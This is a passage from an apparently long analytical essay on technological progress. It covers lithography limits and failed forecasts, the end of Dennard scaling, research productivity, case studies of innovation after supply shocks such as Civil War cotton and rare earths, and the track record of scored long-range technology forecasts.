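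He was right about the materials. From 1997 to 2003 the industry tried to move from 193 nm light to 157 nm light, which required lenses made from large, nearly perfect crystals of calcium fluoride. It then gave up, stayed at 193 nm, and filled the gap between lens and wafer with water. The numerical aperture cannot exceed the refractive index of whatever touches the wafer, which is 1 for air and 1.44 for water at this wavelength. Using water raised the numerical aperture of the best lenses from 0.93 to 1.35.

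Rothschild's figures show how much each term in the formula contributed to progress in the twenty years to 2010. The aperture rose from 0.5 to 1.35, an improvement of 2.7 times, and the factor k₁ fell from 0.7 to 0.27, an improvement of 2.6 times. The wavelength contributed the least, falling from 365 to 193 nm, an improvement of 1.9 times, although the experts of the late 1970s had thought shortening it was the only practical way forward. Together, the three changes took the formula's result from about 510 nm to 39 nm.

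By then k₁ was close to a different kind of limit. For a single exposure of closely spaced lines, it cannot go below 0.25, however good the resist, because the lens then fails to catch the light that carries the pattern, and the image turns a uniform grey. At 193 nm in water, the minimum is 0.25 × 193/1.35, or about 36 nm. This limit has held, and nobody expects it to be broken. Manufacturers got around it by printing more than once. They can print every second line, then shift the wafer and print the lines in between. Or they can print one set of ridges, coat the sides and dissolve the ridges, which leaves two thin walls in place of each ridge. By 2010 engineers had used the second method to reach an effective k₁ of 0.15. Printing more than once added steps, and any misalignment between exposures spoiled the pattern.

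Not every extension worked. Engineers tried to replace the water with liquids of higher refractive index, but they found no transparent liquid with an index above about 1.65 and judged the gain too small to justify the cost. Rothschild concluded that extrapolating from the latest success is risky, and doubted that manufacturers could keep increasing the number of exposures indefinitely.

The next big step was extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Glass and even air absorb it, so Moore's objection applied in full. Engineers went back to mirrors and put the whole light path in a vacuum, rather than finding a transparent material. The machine makes the light by firing a laser at drops of molten tin (McKenzie, Physics World, 2023). Each machine cost more than $150 million, and the Dutch company ASML was the only supplier. The industry had expected EUV as early as 2004,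 but manufacturers didn't begin using it in volume until about 2019.

Pease had classed EUV as a form of X-ray printing and called it "irrational" to keep pursuing it. By that classification, one could say that an X-ray method won. But EUV projects a reduced image, as optical machines do, and most engineers regard it as the successor to optical lithography.

The latest version, High-NA EUV, raises the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which lowers the limit for a single exposure from about 10 nm to 6 nm. In July 2026, ASML confirmed that Intel was the first company to ship a high-volume processor made with it (Chen 2026, *Intel qualifies High-NA EUV for Panther Lake*). Intel uses the $380 million machine for only some layers of a laptop chip, where one exposure replaces several steps on the older machines (Cutress 2026, *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*). More than a million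 wafers had been processed with High-NA EUV by September, but that total includes testing and research (Evertiq 2026, *Intel Foundry and ASML report High NA EUV production milestone*).

The main lithography forecasts compare with events as follows.

| Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | Light will stop at about 1.4 µm, and X-rays or electron beams will replace it before 1990 | Light was approaching 0.2 µm by 1994 |
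| 1994 | Another method will replace light at the leading edge in three or four years | Light still led in 2010 |
| 1995 | Conventional optics will not go beyond 0.18 µm | Lenses in air reached about 65 nm |
| 2002 | Light will not reach 45 nm without a major invention | It did, with water immersion |
| Before 2004 | EUV will be ready as early as 2004 | Volume use began in about 2019 |
| 2005 | Nothing will displace optical lithography within ten years | Correct |

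The 2002 forecast, which Rothschild quotes from an unnamed expert, was strictly correct because it made an exception for a major invention, and immersion was one. It would still have misled anyone who ignored that condition. The other errors came from underestimating how much engineers could still get out of the existing method and overestimating how soon a new one would be ready. Pease's forecast, which did best, assumed only that the established technology would keep improving. Six forecasts are too few for a base rate, and later writers quoted several of them because they had failed.

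Bostrom's 1998 list of fallbacks has a similarly mixed record. Phase-shift masks, larger wafers, extra layers, parallel processors and extreme ultraviolet light proved useful. X-rays in their original form, electron beams and gallium arsenide did not displace the standard methods for mainstream processors. His general expectation was sound because there were many routes, although he could not have said which would work.

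### The end of rising clock speeds

Shrinking transistors used to make them cheaper and faster and reduce the power they used. This followed from a rule that Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues published in 1974. If engineers shrink a transistor to 0.7 of its former length and width, twice as many fit in the same area. Under the rule, they also lower the voltage to 0.7 of its former level. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), the square of the voltage, and how often it switches. The capacitance falls to 0.7 of its former value and the square of the voltage to 0.49, while the switching rate can rise by a factor of 1.43. Each transistor then uses 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or about half, of its former power. A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors and run 43% faster without getting hotter.

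This stopped working in the early 2000s, when transistors shrank below about 100 nm. Electrons began to leak through them even when they were switched off, and lowering the voltage further would have made the leak worse. With the voltage held constant, the same calculation gives 0.7 × 1 × 1.43, or about 1, so each transistor uses as much power as before. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation.

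This abruptly slowed the growth of clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 0.74 megahertz in 1971, and its fastest in 2004 ran at 3,800 megahertz, a doubling every 2.7 years. Twenty years later, its fastest desktop chip reached 6,200 megahertz, and only in short bursts. At the old rate, clock speed would have increased more than 150-fold over those twenty years, instead of 1.6-fold.

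Designers could still add transistors, so they used them to build more processors, or "cores", that work side by side. Graphics processors, first built to draw images for games, take this furthest, with thousands of simple arithmetic units. The gain depends on how much of the job can be divided, a relationship known as Amdahl's law. Training an AI system consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, a job that can be divided very well. But the obstacle of 2005 has now held for two decades for calculations in which every step needs the result of the one before.

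Whether engineers overcame the end of Dennard scaling depends on what the user wanted. A forecaster who predicted in 2000 that computers would keep improving would have been right, but Intel's prediction of ten-gigahertz processors, made at about that time, was wrong.

Processors with many cores soon ran into another difficulty, the "memory wall", because they could calculate faster than ordinary memory chips could supply data. Manufacturers responded by stacking memory chips, joining them with vertical wires through the silicon and mounting the stack right beside the processor. *State of Moore's Law 2025* (2025) puts sales of this high-bandwidth memory at $16 billion in 2024 and projects more than $100 billion by 2030. Packaging, once the cheap final step of enclosing a chip, now also helps designers get round a limit on chip size. A standard lithography machine can expose only about 850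 square millimetres at a time, so designers who want a bigger processor make two chips and join them closely enough to work as one. These remedies have created new demand, and memory and packaging are both in short supply in 2026.

### More researchers for each doubling

Sustaining Moore's law has also taken more and more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

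In a 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the wage of highly educated workers to get an "effective number of researchers". This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year. Output per researcher therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The factor depends heavily on what counts as chip research. It falls to 8 if each firm's spending is counted in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, and rises to about 350 if only Intel is included. The last figure means little because Intel was a new company in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research.

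The 18-fold rise in research effort was spread over about 21 doublings in 43 years, so each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the one before. Bloom and colleagues calculate that diminishing returns were milder in chips than in almost anything else they measured. Research productivity fell fast because the industry was expanding its research so fast, which it could afford to do because demand for better chips kept growing. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that the result should not be surprising. After 25 doublings a chip is more than 30 million times as dense, and there is no obvious reason why the next doubling should be as easy as the first.

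Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021) that the figure of 18 depends heavily on its assumptions. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold over the same period. The critics also start from the lower factor of 8 and suppose that half the remaining research was about other uses of semiconductors, that the most talented people left for software, and that ageing companies became less efficient. On those assumptions, the doublings got easier. The critics do not believe this themselves, and they call it extremely unlikely that the effort needed stayed constant.

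Bloom and colleagues reply that they are asking whether exponential growth is getting harder to sustain. That is the right question for a forecaster, because whether the next doubling arrives on time depends on the effort it requires, however many "ideas" it contains. The doubts about measurement are more serious. Extra researchers may also duplicate one another's work, and *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this sort. When Bloom and colleagues allowed for some duplication, the annual fall in productivity shrank from 6.8% to 5.1%. Productivity does seem to be falling, but the rate is uncertain.

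Later work has questioned whether the same is true outside chips. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed all patenting American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research had risen, but that firms' growth, after allowing for their patents, had weakened. Patents are a poor substitute for chip density as a measure of progress, though, since a company can file many patents on one small improvement. Another study, quoted at length in himaginary's Japanese blog post *研究開発の収益の上昇* (2025), also found no general slowdown in ideas. It makes an exception for narrow fields that researchers have "fished out", and gives the number of transistors on a processor as an example.

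### When transistors stopped getting cheaper

Moore's law began as a claim about cost, and the pessimists' predictions about cost have lately been more accurate. Flamm (2018) found in *Measuring Moore's Law* that while the old pattern lasted, the cost of making a transistor fell by 20 to 30% a year on average. Mack calculated in 2015 that lithography machines cost 100 times as much as they had 35 years earlier, but printed wafers 100 times as fast.

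Mack also saw the rising cost of silicon offsetting more of the savings from smaller transistors. For about a decade, the cost of each square centimetre of finished silicon had risen by 10% a year, while the area of a transistor had shrunk by 25% a year. The cost of a transistor was therefore still falling, since 1.10 × 0.75 is 0.825, but more slowly than before. If the cost of silicon rose by a third each year instead, transistors would stop getting cheaper. Mack thought that people might look back on 2015 as the turning point.

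He was roughly right. In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (2025), Hutcheson, an industry analyst who had championed the law for forty years, declared it dead because the cost of a wafer was rising faster than the density of transistors on it. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) reports that the cost per transistor had been almost flat for several generations and is now rising in the two newest processes of TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of most advanced chips. These are analysts' estimates, because manufacturers keep their costs secret. They fit the finding in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) that price data on computing are consistent with a slowdown.

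Chips are further from their physical limits than the names of the manufacturing processes suggest. "2 nm" is a marketing term, and McKenzie puts the distance between neighbouring transistor gates on such chips at about 50 nm. Moore said late in life that the limits "keep receding", but he made exceptions for the size of atoms and the speed of light. Neither has stopped engineers yet, and cost became a problem first.

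In 1995 Moore concluded that the pace of progress would come to depend on money, because costs were growing exponentially and revenue could not do so for long. He pointed out that a typical machine for making chips had cost $12,000 when he co-founded Intel in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. He also calculated that if chip sales kept growing at their past rate, they would reach 10% of the world's output by about 2025, which he thought absurd. TSMC's first 2 nm factory was priced at $33 billion, compared with $15 billion to $20 billion for a factory two generations older, and McKenzie counted only four companies still able to develop chips at that level.

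## Supply shocks: what happened when an essential input was cut off

Engineers had years to prepare for the limits on chips, but a war or embargo can cut an industry off from an essential input within months. Economists have studied several such episodes to see how much invention made up for the loss.

These shocks are a better test of ingenuity than remembered successes such as the Wright brothers' flight, because they are remembered whether or not anyone overcame them. The American Civil War would be famous however British mills had responded to the loss of cotton. A shock also hits some industries harder than others, and the less exposed ones show roughly what would have happened without it. Suppose that after an embargo, patents rise from 100 a year to 150 in the exposed industries and from 100 to 120 elsewhere. Since patents rose in both groups, the embargo explains only the difference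 between 120 and 150, an increase of 25%. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the embargo. Nobody can check that directly, though similar trends beforehand make it more believable.

Some selection bias remains. Economists study shocks that left good records, and they may be more likely to write about a shock that led to a burst of invention than one that only closed factories.

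### Cotton during the American Civil War

In 1860 cotton textiles were Britain's largest export, and 77% of the raw cotton came from the American South. The Union navy began to blockade Southern ports in April 1861. British output of cotton textiles fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked short hours. India had supplied 17% of the cotton and was the only other major source, but its cotton was hard to use. The seeds were small and clung tightly to the fibres, American gins (machines for removing seeds) cut the fibres up, and middlemen added dirt and salt water to increase the weight.

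Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, examined whether inventors worked on these problems. He identified three kinds of machine that mattered most for Indian cotton: gins, machines for opening and cleaning the compressed fibres, and the parts of carding machines that remove dirt. He compared patents for these with patents for 19 other kinds of preparing and spinning equipment between 1855 and 1876. According to Hanlon's 2014 draft, the three made up 4 to 6% of the patents before the war and more than 15% during it. Their share peaked in 1863 and was back to 6% by 1867. Patenting of the three kinds roughly tripled relative to the other machines.

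Many patents are worthless, so Hanlon also counted only those whose owners paid a renewal fee after three years, which fewer than 18% did. These renewed patents rose nearly fourfold, but the exposed group had only three kinds of machine, and his most cautious statistical test could not rule out chance for this increase. The tripling of all patents passed the same test.

The quickest inventions were changes to existing equipment. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker, took wartime orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines. Patents for gins peaked later, in 1863 and 1864, because gin inventions often required a wholly new machine and British firms had little experience making gins. Dobson & Barlow had made none before the war and went through four designs in four years.

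The new machines seem to have worked. Hanlon estimates that in 1862 the mills lost about 22% of the weight of Indian cotton as waste, compared with 9.6% for other cotton. By 1866–68 the loss for Indian cotton had fallen to between 15.5% and 17.9%. These estimates are rough because Hanlon attributes the whole rise in waste after 1860 to the switch to Indian cotton.

Prices also suggest that better machines made Indian cotton more valuable to the mills. Indian cotton at first became cheaper relative to American cotton, as expected when so much more of it was arriving. But its relative price began to recover in October 1862, even though India's share of British imports had risen from 17% to 74% in two years. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton, which inventors paid little attention to because the quantities were small, also became plentiful relative to American cotton, but their relative prices mostly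 stayed low.

Despite these inventions, the industry had four bad years, with British cotton consumption well below its pre-war level until the war ended in 1865. Consumption then recovered almost at once. American cotton remained scarce until about 1870, so Indian cotton and the machines that could handle it probably helped. Inventors had reason to prepare for a long shortage, because some people thought the South would never grow as much cotton without slavery. Hanlon also cannot rule out that some of the progress came from practice in building the machines rather than from deliberate research.

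### Rare earths after 2010

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts for magnets, catalysts, lamps and other products. China mined 98% of the world's supply in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72%. That September, after a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats, it reportedly stopped shipments to Japan. Prices rose tenfold for some of the metals and 45-fold for cerium. They stayed high for about five years, until China lost a case at the World Trade Organization and removed the quotas.

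In the working paper *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025, revised March 2026), Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues measured how industries in the 50 largest economies responded. They calculated each industry's exposure from how much of each metal it needed, directly or through suppliers, and how hard that metal was to replace. They also collected about 30,000 rare-earth patents and used GPT-4 to pick out those that helped manufacturers use the metals more efficiently or do without them. In one of these, the Korean firm Daesung Electric redesigned a position sensor to work without a rare-earth magnet and cited the recent price rise as the reason.

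Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average produced 7.4% more of these patents after 2010. Within China, where the metals remained cheap, Alfaro and colleagues found no clear effect. Exports from the more exposed industries outside China also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, or about 3% over eight years. These industries sold larger quantities, so higher prices alone don't explain the faster growth.

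Both figures compare industries with one another. They would be the same if the embargo had harmed every industry but harmed the exposed ones less, so they don't show that the embargo benefited anyone. To estimate the total effect, Alfaro and colleagues built a model of world trade and ran it twice, first with technology fixed and then with firms free to redirect their research. The model gives these losses in consumption:

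| Region | Technology fixed | With innovation | Share of loss offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 0.076% | 0.021% | 72% |
| United States | 0.039% | 0.009% | 77% |
| Japan | 0.047% | 0.012% | 74% |

Alfaro and colleagues write that innovation offset the harm to other countries "almost entirely", but by their own figures it offset about three quarters. They set one of the model's parameters to reproduce the rise in patents, so the table's consumption figures are the model's estimates of what that rise would imply, not a separate measurement.

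The losses were tiny even with fixed technology, because rare earths account for so little of the cost of the products that contain them. The International Energy Agency (IEA) calculates that tripling their price would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car. By the same arithmetic, a tenfold rise would add about 0.5% and a 45-fold rise about 2%. Most manufacturers could therefore afford to pay more while they looked for alternatives, as long as they could still find the metal for sale.

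New mines took longer to help. The Mountain Pass mine in California reopened, went bankrupt and did not restart until 2018. The burst of patenting faded after the restrictions ended in 2015. Firms had found ways to use rare earths more efficiently, but they still needed them. By 2025 the world was using about twice as much of these metals as in 2010, and China still mined about 60% of them and processed about 90%. After China restricted exports of seven rare earths and of magnets in April 2025, Ford had to stop work at a Chicago car plant for about a week.

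### Oil after 1973

The oil shocks of the 1970s affected a far larger input. Hassler and colleagues modelled how research can make energy easier to replace over time. Using American data from 1949 to 2009, they estimated that energy-saving technology improved by 0.1% a year until 1973 and by 2.54% a year afterwards. At the later rate, the same amount of fuel supports about two and a half times as much output after 36 years.

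Hassler and colleagues inferred energy-saving technology from a production function, using output, fuel use and energy's share of income. They assumed an elasticity of substitution of 0.02 between energy and other inputs, so doubling energy's share of income changes the estimate by only about 1.4%. Their measure of energy-saving technology is therefore almost the same as output per unit of fossil fuel.

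That ratio can rise for reasons other than invention. The economy may move from manufacturing to services, import more energy-intensive goods, or replace coal and oil with nuclear power, which the data exclude. Hassler and colleagues checked the first possibility and found a similar but weaker break in the trend within manufacturing. They had no unaffected economy for comparison, so the evidence of causation is weaker than in the cotton and rare-earth studies, but the ratio's trend, flat for 25 years, did turn sharply upwards just when oil became expensive.

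Clancy points out that much of the gain came well after energy prices had fallen again, and that renewable energy did not displace a significant share of fossil fuels for decades. The gains may also have slowed other innovation. Technology that saves capital and labour advanced more slowly while energy-saving technology advanced faster, as one would expect if the two compete for the same researchers, although other things also slowed productivity in the 1970s.

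### American aircraft factories in the Second World War

In 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 military aircraft. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets thought the country could not build that many. According to Clancy, American factories later built 100,000 in a single year. The shock in this case was a surge in orders, and the obstacle was a shortage of workers and factory space.

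*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024) found that larger orders made wartime aircraft factories more productive, mainly those already working close to capacity. Factories with spare capacity could fill the orders by using it. Economists had long known that wartime factories became more productive as they built more, but the armed forces might simply have given more orders to the best factories. To rule this out, Ilzetzki used changes in military strategy. When the armed forces needed more of one type of aircraft, the factories that made it received more orders whether or not they were efficient.

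Ilzetzki's 2021 slides include an early estimate that productivity rose by 0.2% for each 1% increase in demand. If that held over a large range, doubling orders would raise productivity by about 15%, and the rest of the extra output would have to come from more labour and machinery. Ingenuity therefore made a minor contribution to the expansion.

The managers mostly relied on methods that had already worked in other industries. They replaced craft assembly with production lines, gave work to outside suppliers and reduced absenteeism. This is much better evidence of how quickly firms can adopt known solutions under pressure than of how quickly anyone finds new ones.

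### When substitutes recover only part of the loss

Innovation did much less for American farmers facing a hotter climate. *Does Directed Innovation Mitigate Climate Damage?* (Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry, 2023) measured how much extreme heat had increased where each crop grew. Seed companies and other inventors had shifted their efforts towards the crops that suffered most, and heat did less harm in counties that grew crops with more of this new technology. Even so, the paper estimated that innovation had offset only about 20% of the potential loss in farmland value since 1960 and would offset about 13% of the damage projected by 2100.

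That is far below the three quarters in the rare-earth model, although one figure is about land values and the other about consumption. One plausible reason is that a manufacturer can redesign a sensor to avoid using a magnet, but a plant breeder has to keep the plant alive in whatever weather comes. New varieties can even make the damage worse if they do best in the mild conditions that are disappearing.

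Metals vary just as widely. *On the materials basis of modern society*, by Graedel, Harper and colleagues, begins with two well-known workarounds. When civil war in Zaire interrupted the supply of cobalt in the 1970s, researchers at General Motors and elsewhere developed excellent magnets without it. When rhenium ran short, General Electric developed turbine alloys that used little or none. To find out whether such cases were typical, Graedel and colleagues examined all 62 metals and metalloids (elements with some of the properties of metals).

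"On the materials basis of modern society" (2015) rates the substitutes for 62 metals and metalloids. For each one, it lists the uses that make up at least 80% of consumption, usually three to five, and rates the best substitute in each use as exemplary, good, adequate or poor, based on specialists' answers and a literature search. Tungsten is in the middle of the range. Half of it goes into hard cutting tools, where boron nitride is an adequate replacement, while molybdenum is a good one in lamp filaments and tool steel. None of the 62 has exemplary substitutes for all its major uses. For a dozen, the substitutes for the major uses are inadequate or do not seem to exist.

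The survey covers both ordinary and exotic metals, so it has much less selection bias than a list of famous workarounds. But it rates the substitutes that specialists knew of around 2008, and cannot show what researchers would have found if a metal had run out. Alfaro and colleagues used these ratings to measure exposure, and found that the industries whose metals were hardest to replace responded with more patents. A poor rating therefore doesn't mean nothing can be done, since a firm may be able to use less of a metal it cannot replace.

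Some of the ratings are probably too generous. The best substitute for a rare earth or a platinum-group metal is usually another metal from the same group, and the same embargo or mine closure might make both scarce. Engineers also keep adding to the list of metals they depend on. *The Material Basis of Modern Technologies* reports that, in a text search of 5.1 million American patents from 1976 to 2015, more than a tenth relied on at least one of 13 rare metals.

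### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

The best-known test of whether ingenuity overcomes scarcity is a bet made in 1980. The economist Julian Simon, who thought people would always find more of a scarce material or a replacement for it, offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to exhaust them, accepted with two colleagues. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay him. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms. The basket had lost more than half its value, so Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

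Simon had predicted the outcome and let his opponents choose the metals, so he wasn't picking a success in hindsight. But he was lucky with the decade, because metal prices were high in 1980 and a recession soon reduced demand. Tin fell furthest, largely because an international cartel that had been propping up its price ran out of money in 1985. The investor Jeremy Grantham later calculated that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the bet had run until 2011.

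Katherine Kiel and two colleagues calculated the outcome of the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008, and reported in 2010 that Ehrlich would have won more than half the time. In 2020 Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy compared metal prices with wages instead of consumer prices and found that Simon would usually have won. Both results can be right because wages have risen faster than prices in general, so a metal can become more expensive relative to other goods and still take fewer hours of work to buy. The evidence is also weaker than the number of periods makes it look, because the periods overlap. A bet from 1950 to 1960 shares nine of its ten years with one from 1951 to 1961, and a century contains only ten separate decades.

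Even a long run of such bets would be a poor measure of ingenuity, because prices also respond to recessions, cartels and new customers. When China's growth drove up the price of copper after 2003, mines produced more of it and builders kept wiring houses. Simon's critics could have won such a bet in a decade when no industry lacked the metal it needed.

### Replacing an input and inventing a technology

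In all the shocks that produced a strong response, people already had a working technology and needed to keep it going with less of some input. British mills were already spinning some Indian cotton before the war. Motor makers who could not get rare earths knew that ordinary ferrite magnets would work, though the motor would be about 30% heavier. Aircraft managers could visit a car factory to see a production line. They all knew the goal was possible, and they could measure each improvement against a product they already made. A country that loses access to advanced AI chips through export controls is in a similar position.

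The studies cover only technologies that already existed, so they don't show how often people succeed in making something new, such as a fusion power plant or an HIV vaccine. The three-quarters figure from the rare-earth model is not a sensible estimate of that chance, because it is the share of a loss that innovation made up, and a partly developed vaccine gives no protection.

Wartime need produced the atomic bomb within a few years, but physicists had already split uranium before the war, and the engineers started from that discovery. Clancy makes the same point about radar. When the necessary knowledge is missing, urgent demand tends to produce attempts to reuse what already exists. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers started many new clinical trials, but most of them tested existing drugs to see whether they happened to work against the virus, and most of those drugs failed.

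## Scored forecasts: how often predicted technologies arrived

To measure how often people succeed in developing new technologies, a researcher needs a list of expected technologies written before the outcomes were known. Old books, official reports and surveys contain many such lists. Scoring every prediction on a list avoids the worst of the selection bias in collections of famous mistakes.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

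In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed a hundred technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel score the list, and the panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts correct. Muehlhauser (2017), in a study of long-range forecasting for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, puts the figure at about 45%.

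Eight experts rated each innovation from 1 to 5. A 1 or 2 meant it had arrived, a 3 that it might still arrive, and a 4 or 5 that the prediction was wrong. An innovation passed if its average rating was 2 or lower. This rule was strict, since an innovation that seven experts rated 2 and the eighth rated 3 would average 2.125 and fail. The best-rated predictions included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

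Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. That may be a weaker claim than expecting 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, but Muehlhauser points to the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as roughly even bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one correspond to a probability of 83%, so they must have thought each innovation on the main list was likelier than that. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

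About 80% of the predictions in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to trends that forecasters could see in 1967, when computing and communication were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which helped keep the trends going.

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) scored predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise improved accuracy only weakly, if at all, and specialists did no better in their own fields. This supports the optimists' premise that experts are poor judges of which obstacles will last. But Wise also found that predictions of change were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of no change.

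### Whether events came on time

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether predicted events happened near the forecast date. They allowed an error of 30% of the forecast period, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that about 38% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

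Open Philanthropy then commissioned a larger study of forecasts looking at least ten years ahead. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and could check 435 of them. Under the same 30% rule, 35% of those succeeded. The rate was 37% for the 128 technology forecasts and 18% for forecasts about the economy. Mullins estimated that random guesses would have succeeded 21% of the time.

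In this sample, forecasts looking more than twenty years ahead succeeded about as often (36%) as ten-year forecasts (34%). But distant forecasts were easier to get right under the scoring rule, because a 30% margin covers more years over a longer period. The window is seven years for a ten-year forecast and nineteen for a thirty-year one. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 12% of the time in the first case and 32% in the second, so the ten-year forecasts did much better than guessing and the longest ones only slightly better.

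Forecasts extrapolated from data succeeded 48% of the time, and those based on expert opinion 16%. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation survey, so their low success rate may reflect that survey more than experts in general. Mullins concludes that every method beat guessing, but her test could only have shown that a method was clearly worse than guessing. Expert opinion scored below the 21% expected from chance, but the gap was small enough that it could have been bad luck.

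Both studies found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This does not rule out a general bias towards optimism, because Mullins could measure an error in timing only when the event had happened. After dropping a few extreme errors, she had dates for 236 of 423 events, of which 152 fell inside the allowed window and 84 outside it. The other 187 had no date, either because the event had not happened or because she did not look for dates for that kind of forecast, such as a prediction that something would stay the same. If most of the 187 count as late, forecasters expected events too soon far more often than too late.

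Nineteen of the events in the expert forecasts have dates, and these happened about six years earlier than predicted, on average. Another thirty-nine have no date. The experts were too pessimistic about many of the events that happened, but too optimistic about many of the others.

### Whether the technology arrived at all

Kott and Perconti, both of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, used a looser test. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five works published in the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior army scientists to score each from 0 to 1. A statement scored 1 if, by 2020, any country had tested a complete working system, offered one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

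Several choices helped to raise that figure. A forecast could count as correct even if armies had not adopted the technology, and the technology could arrive at any time up to 2020. Kott and Perconti also left out vague statements and reworded others in 2018, when they could already see how most of the forecasts had turned out. However, they removed conditions such as "if sufficient progress is made" and scored those statements as firm predictions, which worked against the forecasters.

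Japan has the longest series of forecasts. Since 1971 the government has run a survey about every five years, asking experts when they expect hundreds of specific advances. These are Delphi surveys, which put the same questions to a group at least twice and show its members the overall results in between. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that later experts judged about 70% of the 4,320 topics in the first five surveys to have come true at least in part. They ignored the predicted dates, because it was often hard to say exactly when a topic had come true.

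Most of the successful forecasts in the Delphi surveys were only partly realised. According to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), about 20 years after the 1971 survey, assessors judged 28% of its topics fully realised, 36% partly realised and 36% unrealised. For the 1992 survey, the figures were 10%, 58% and 32%. Later surveys asked more about basic science, so the drop in fully realised topics does not prove that obstacles have become harder to overcome.

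Yokoo adds that topics keep moving from partly to fully realised over time, but the unrealised share stays at about 30%. She infers that the unrealised topics are out of reach for decades or have become pointless. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that almost everything experts expect will happen if we wait a little longer.

| Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
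| American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or on the way | Under half |
| 100 innovations, predicted in 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of 2 or lower | About 45% |
| Technology forecasts more than ten years ahead, scored in 2013 | Within 30% of the forecast period | 14% |
| 128 technology forecasts at least ten years ahead, scored in 2018 | Within 30% of the forecast period | 37% |
| 81 military technologies, predicted in the 1990s for 2020 | A working system exists somewhere | Average score 0.76 |
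| 4,320 Japanese survey topics, 1971–1992 | At least partly realised at any date | About 70% |

The results depend heavily on how success is defined, so the table can support either optimism or scepticism. Fewer than half of the forecasts succeeded when the technology had to arrive on time, but about seven in ten did when it only had to exist at least in part.

The pattern by field is more consistent. Kott and Perconti's average was 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles. Weapons aimed at visible targets, including lasers and electromagnetic guns, scored only 0.50. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. In Japan's forecasts, a high share of information technology topics were fully realised, while transport and energy did poorly. A forecaster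 should therefore start with a higher estimate for a new kind of software than for a new kind of power station. If Albright's explanation is right, this advantage depends on the underlying trends continuing, so it may not apply to software that needs a sudden breakthrough.

### Why forecasts fail

None of these rates is the base rate that the argument about obstacles needs, because a technology can fail to arrive without meeting any technical obstacle. Kahn and Wiener's list included artificial moons to light large areas at night, which nobody has had much reason to build. The Japanese assessors recorded why topics had failed, and their verdicts on the 1992 survey include very different reasons:

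| Topic | Expected by | Main reason it had not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine against HIV | 2003 | Technical difficulty |
| Printing features under 10 nm with synchrotron light | 2004 | Cost |
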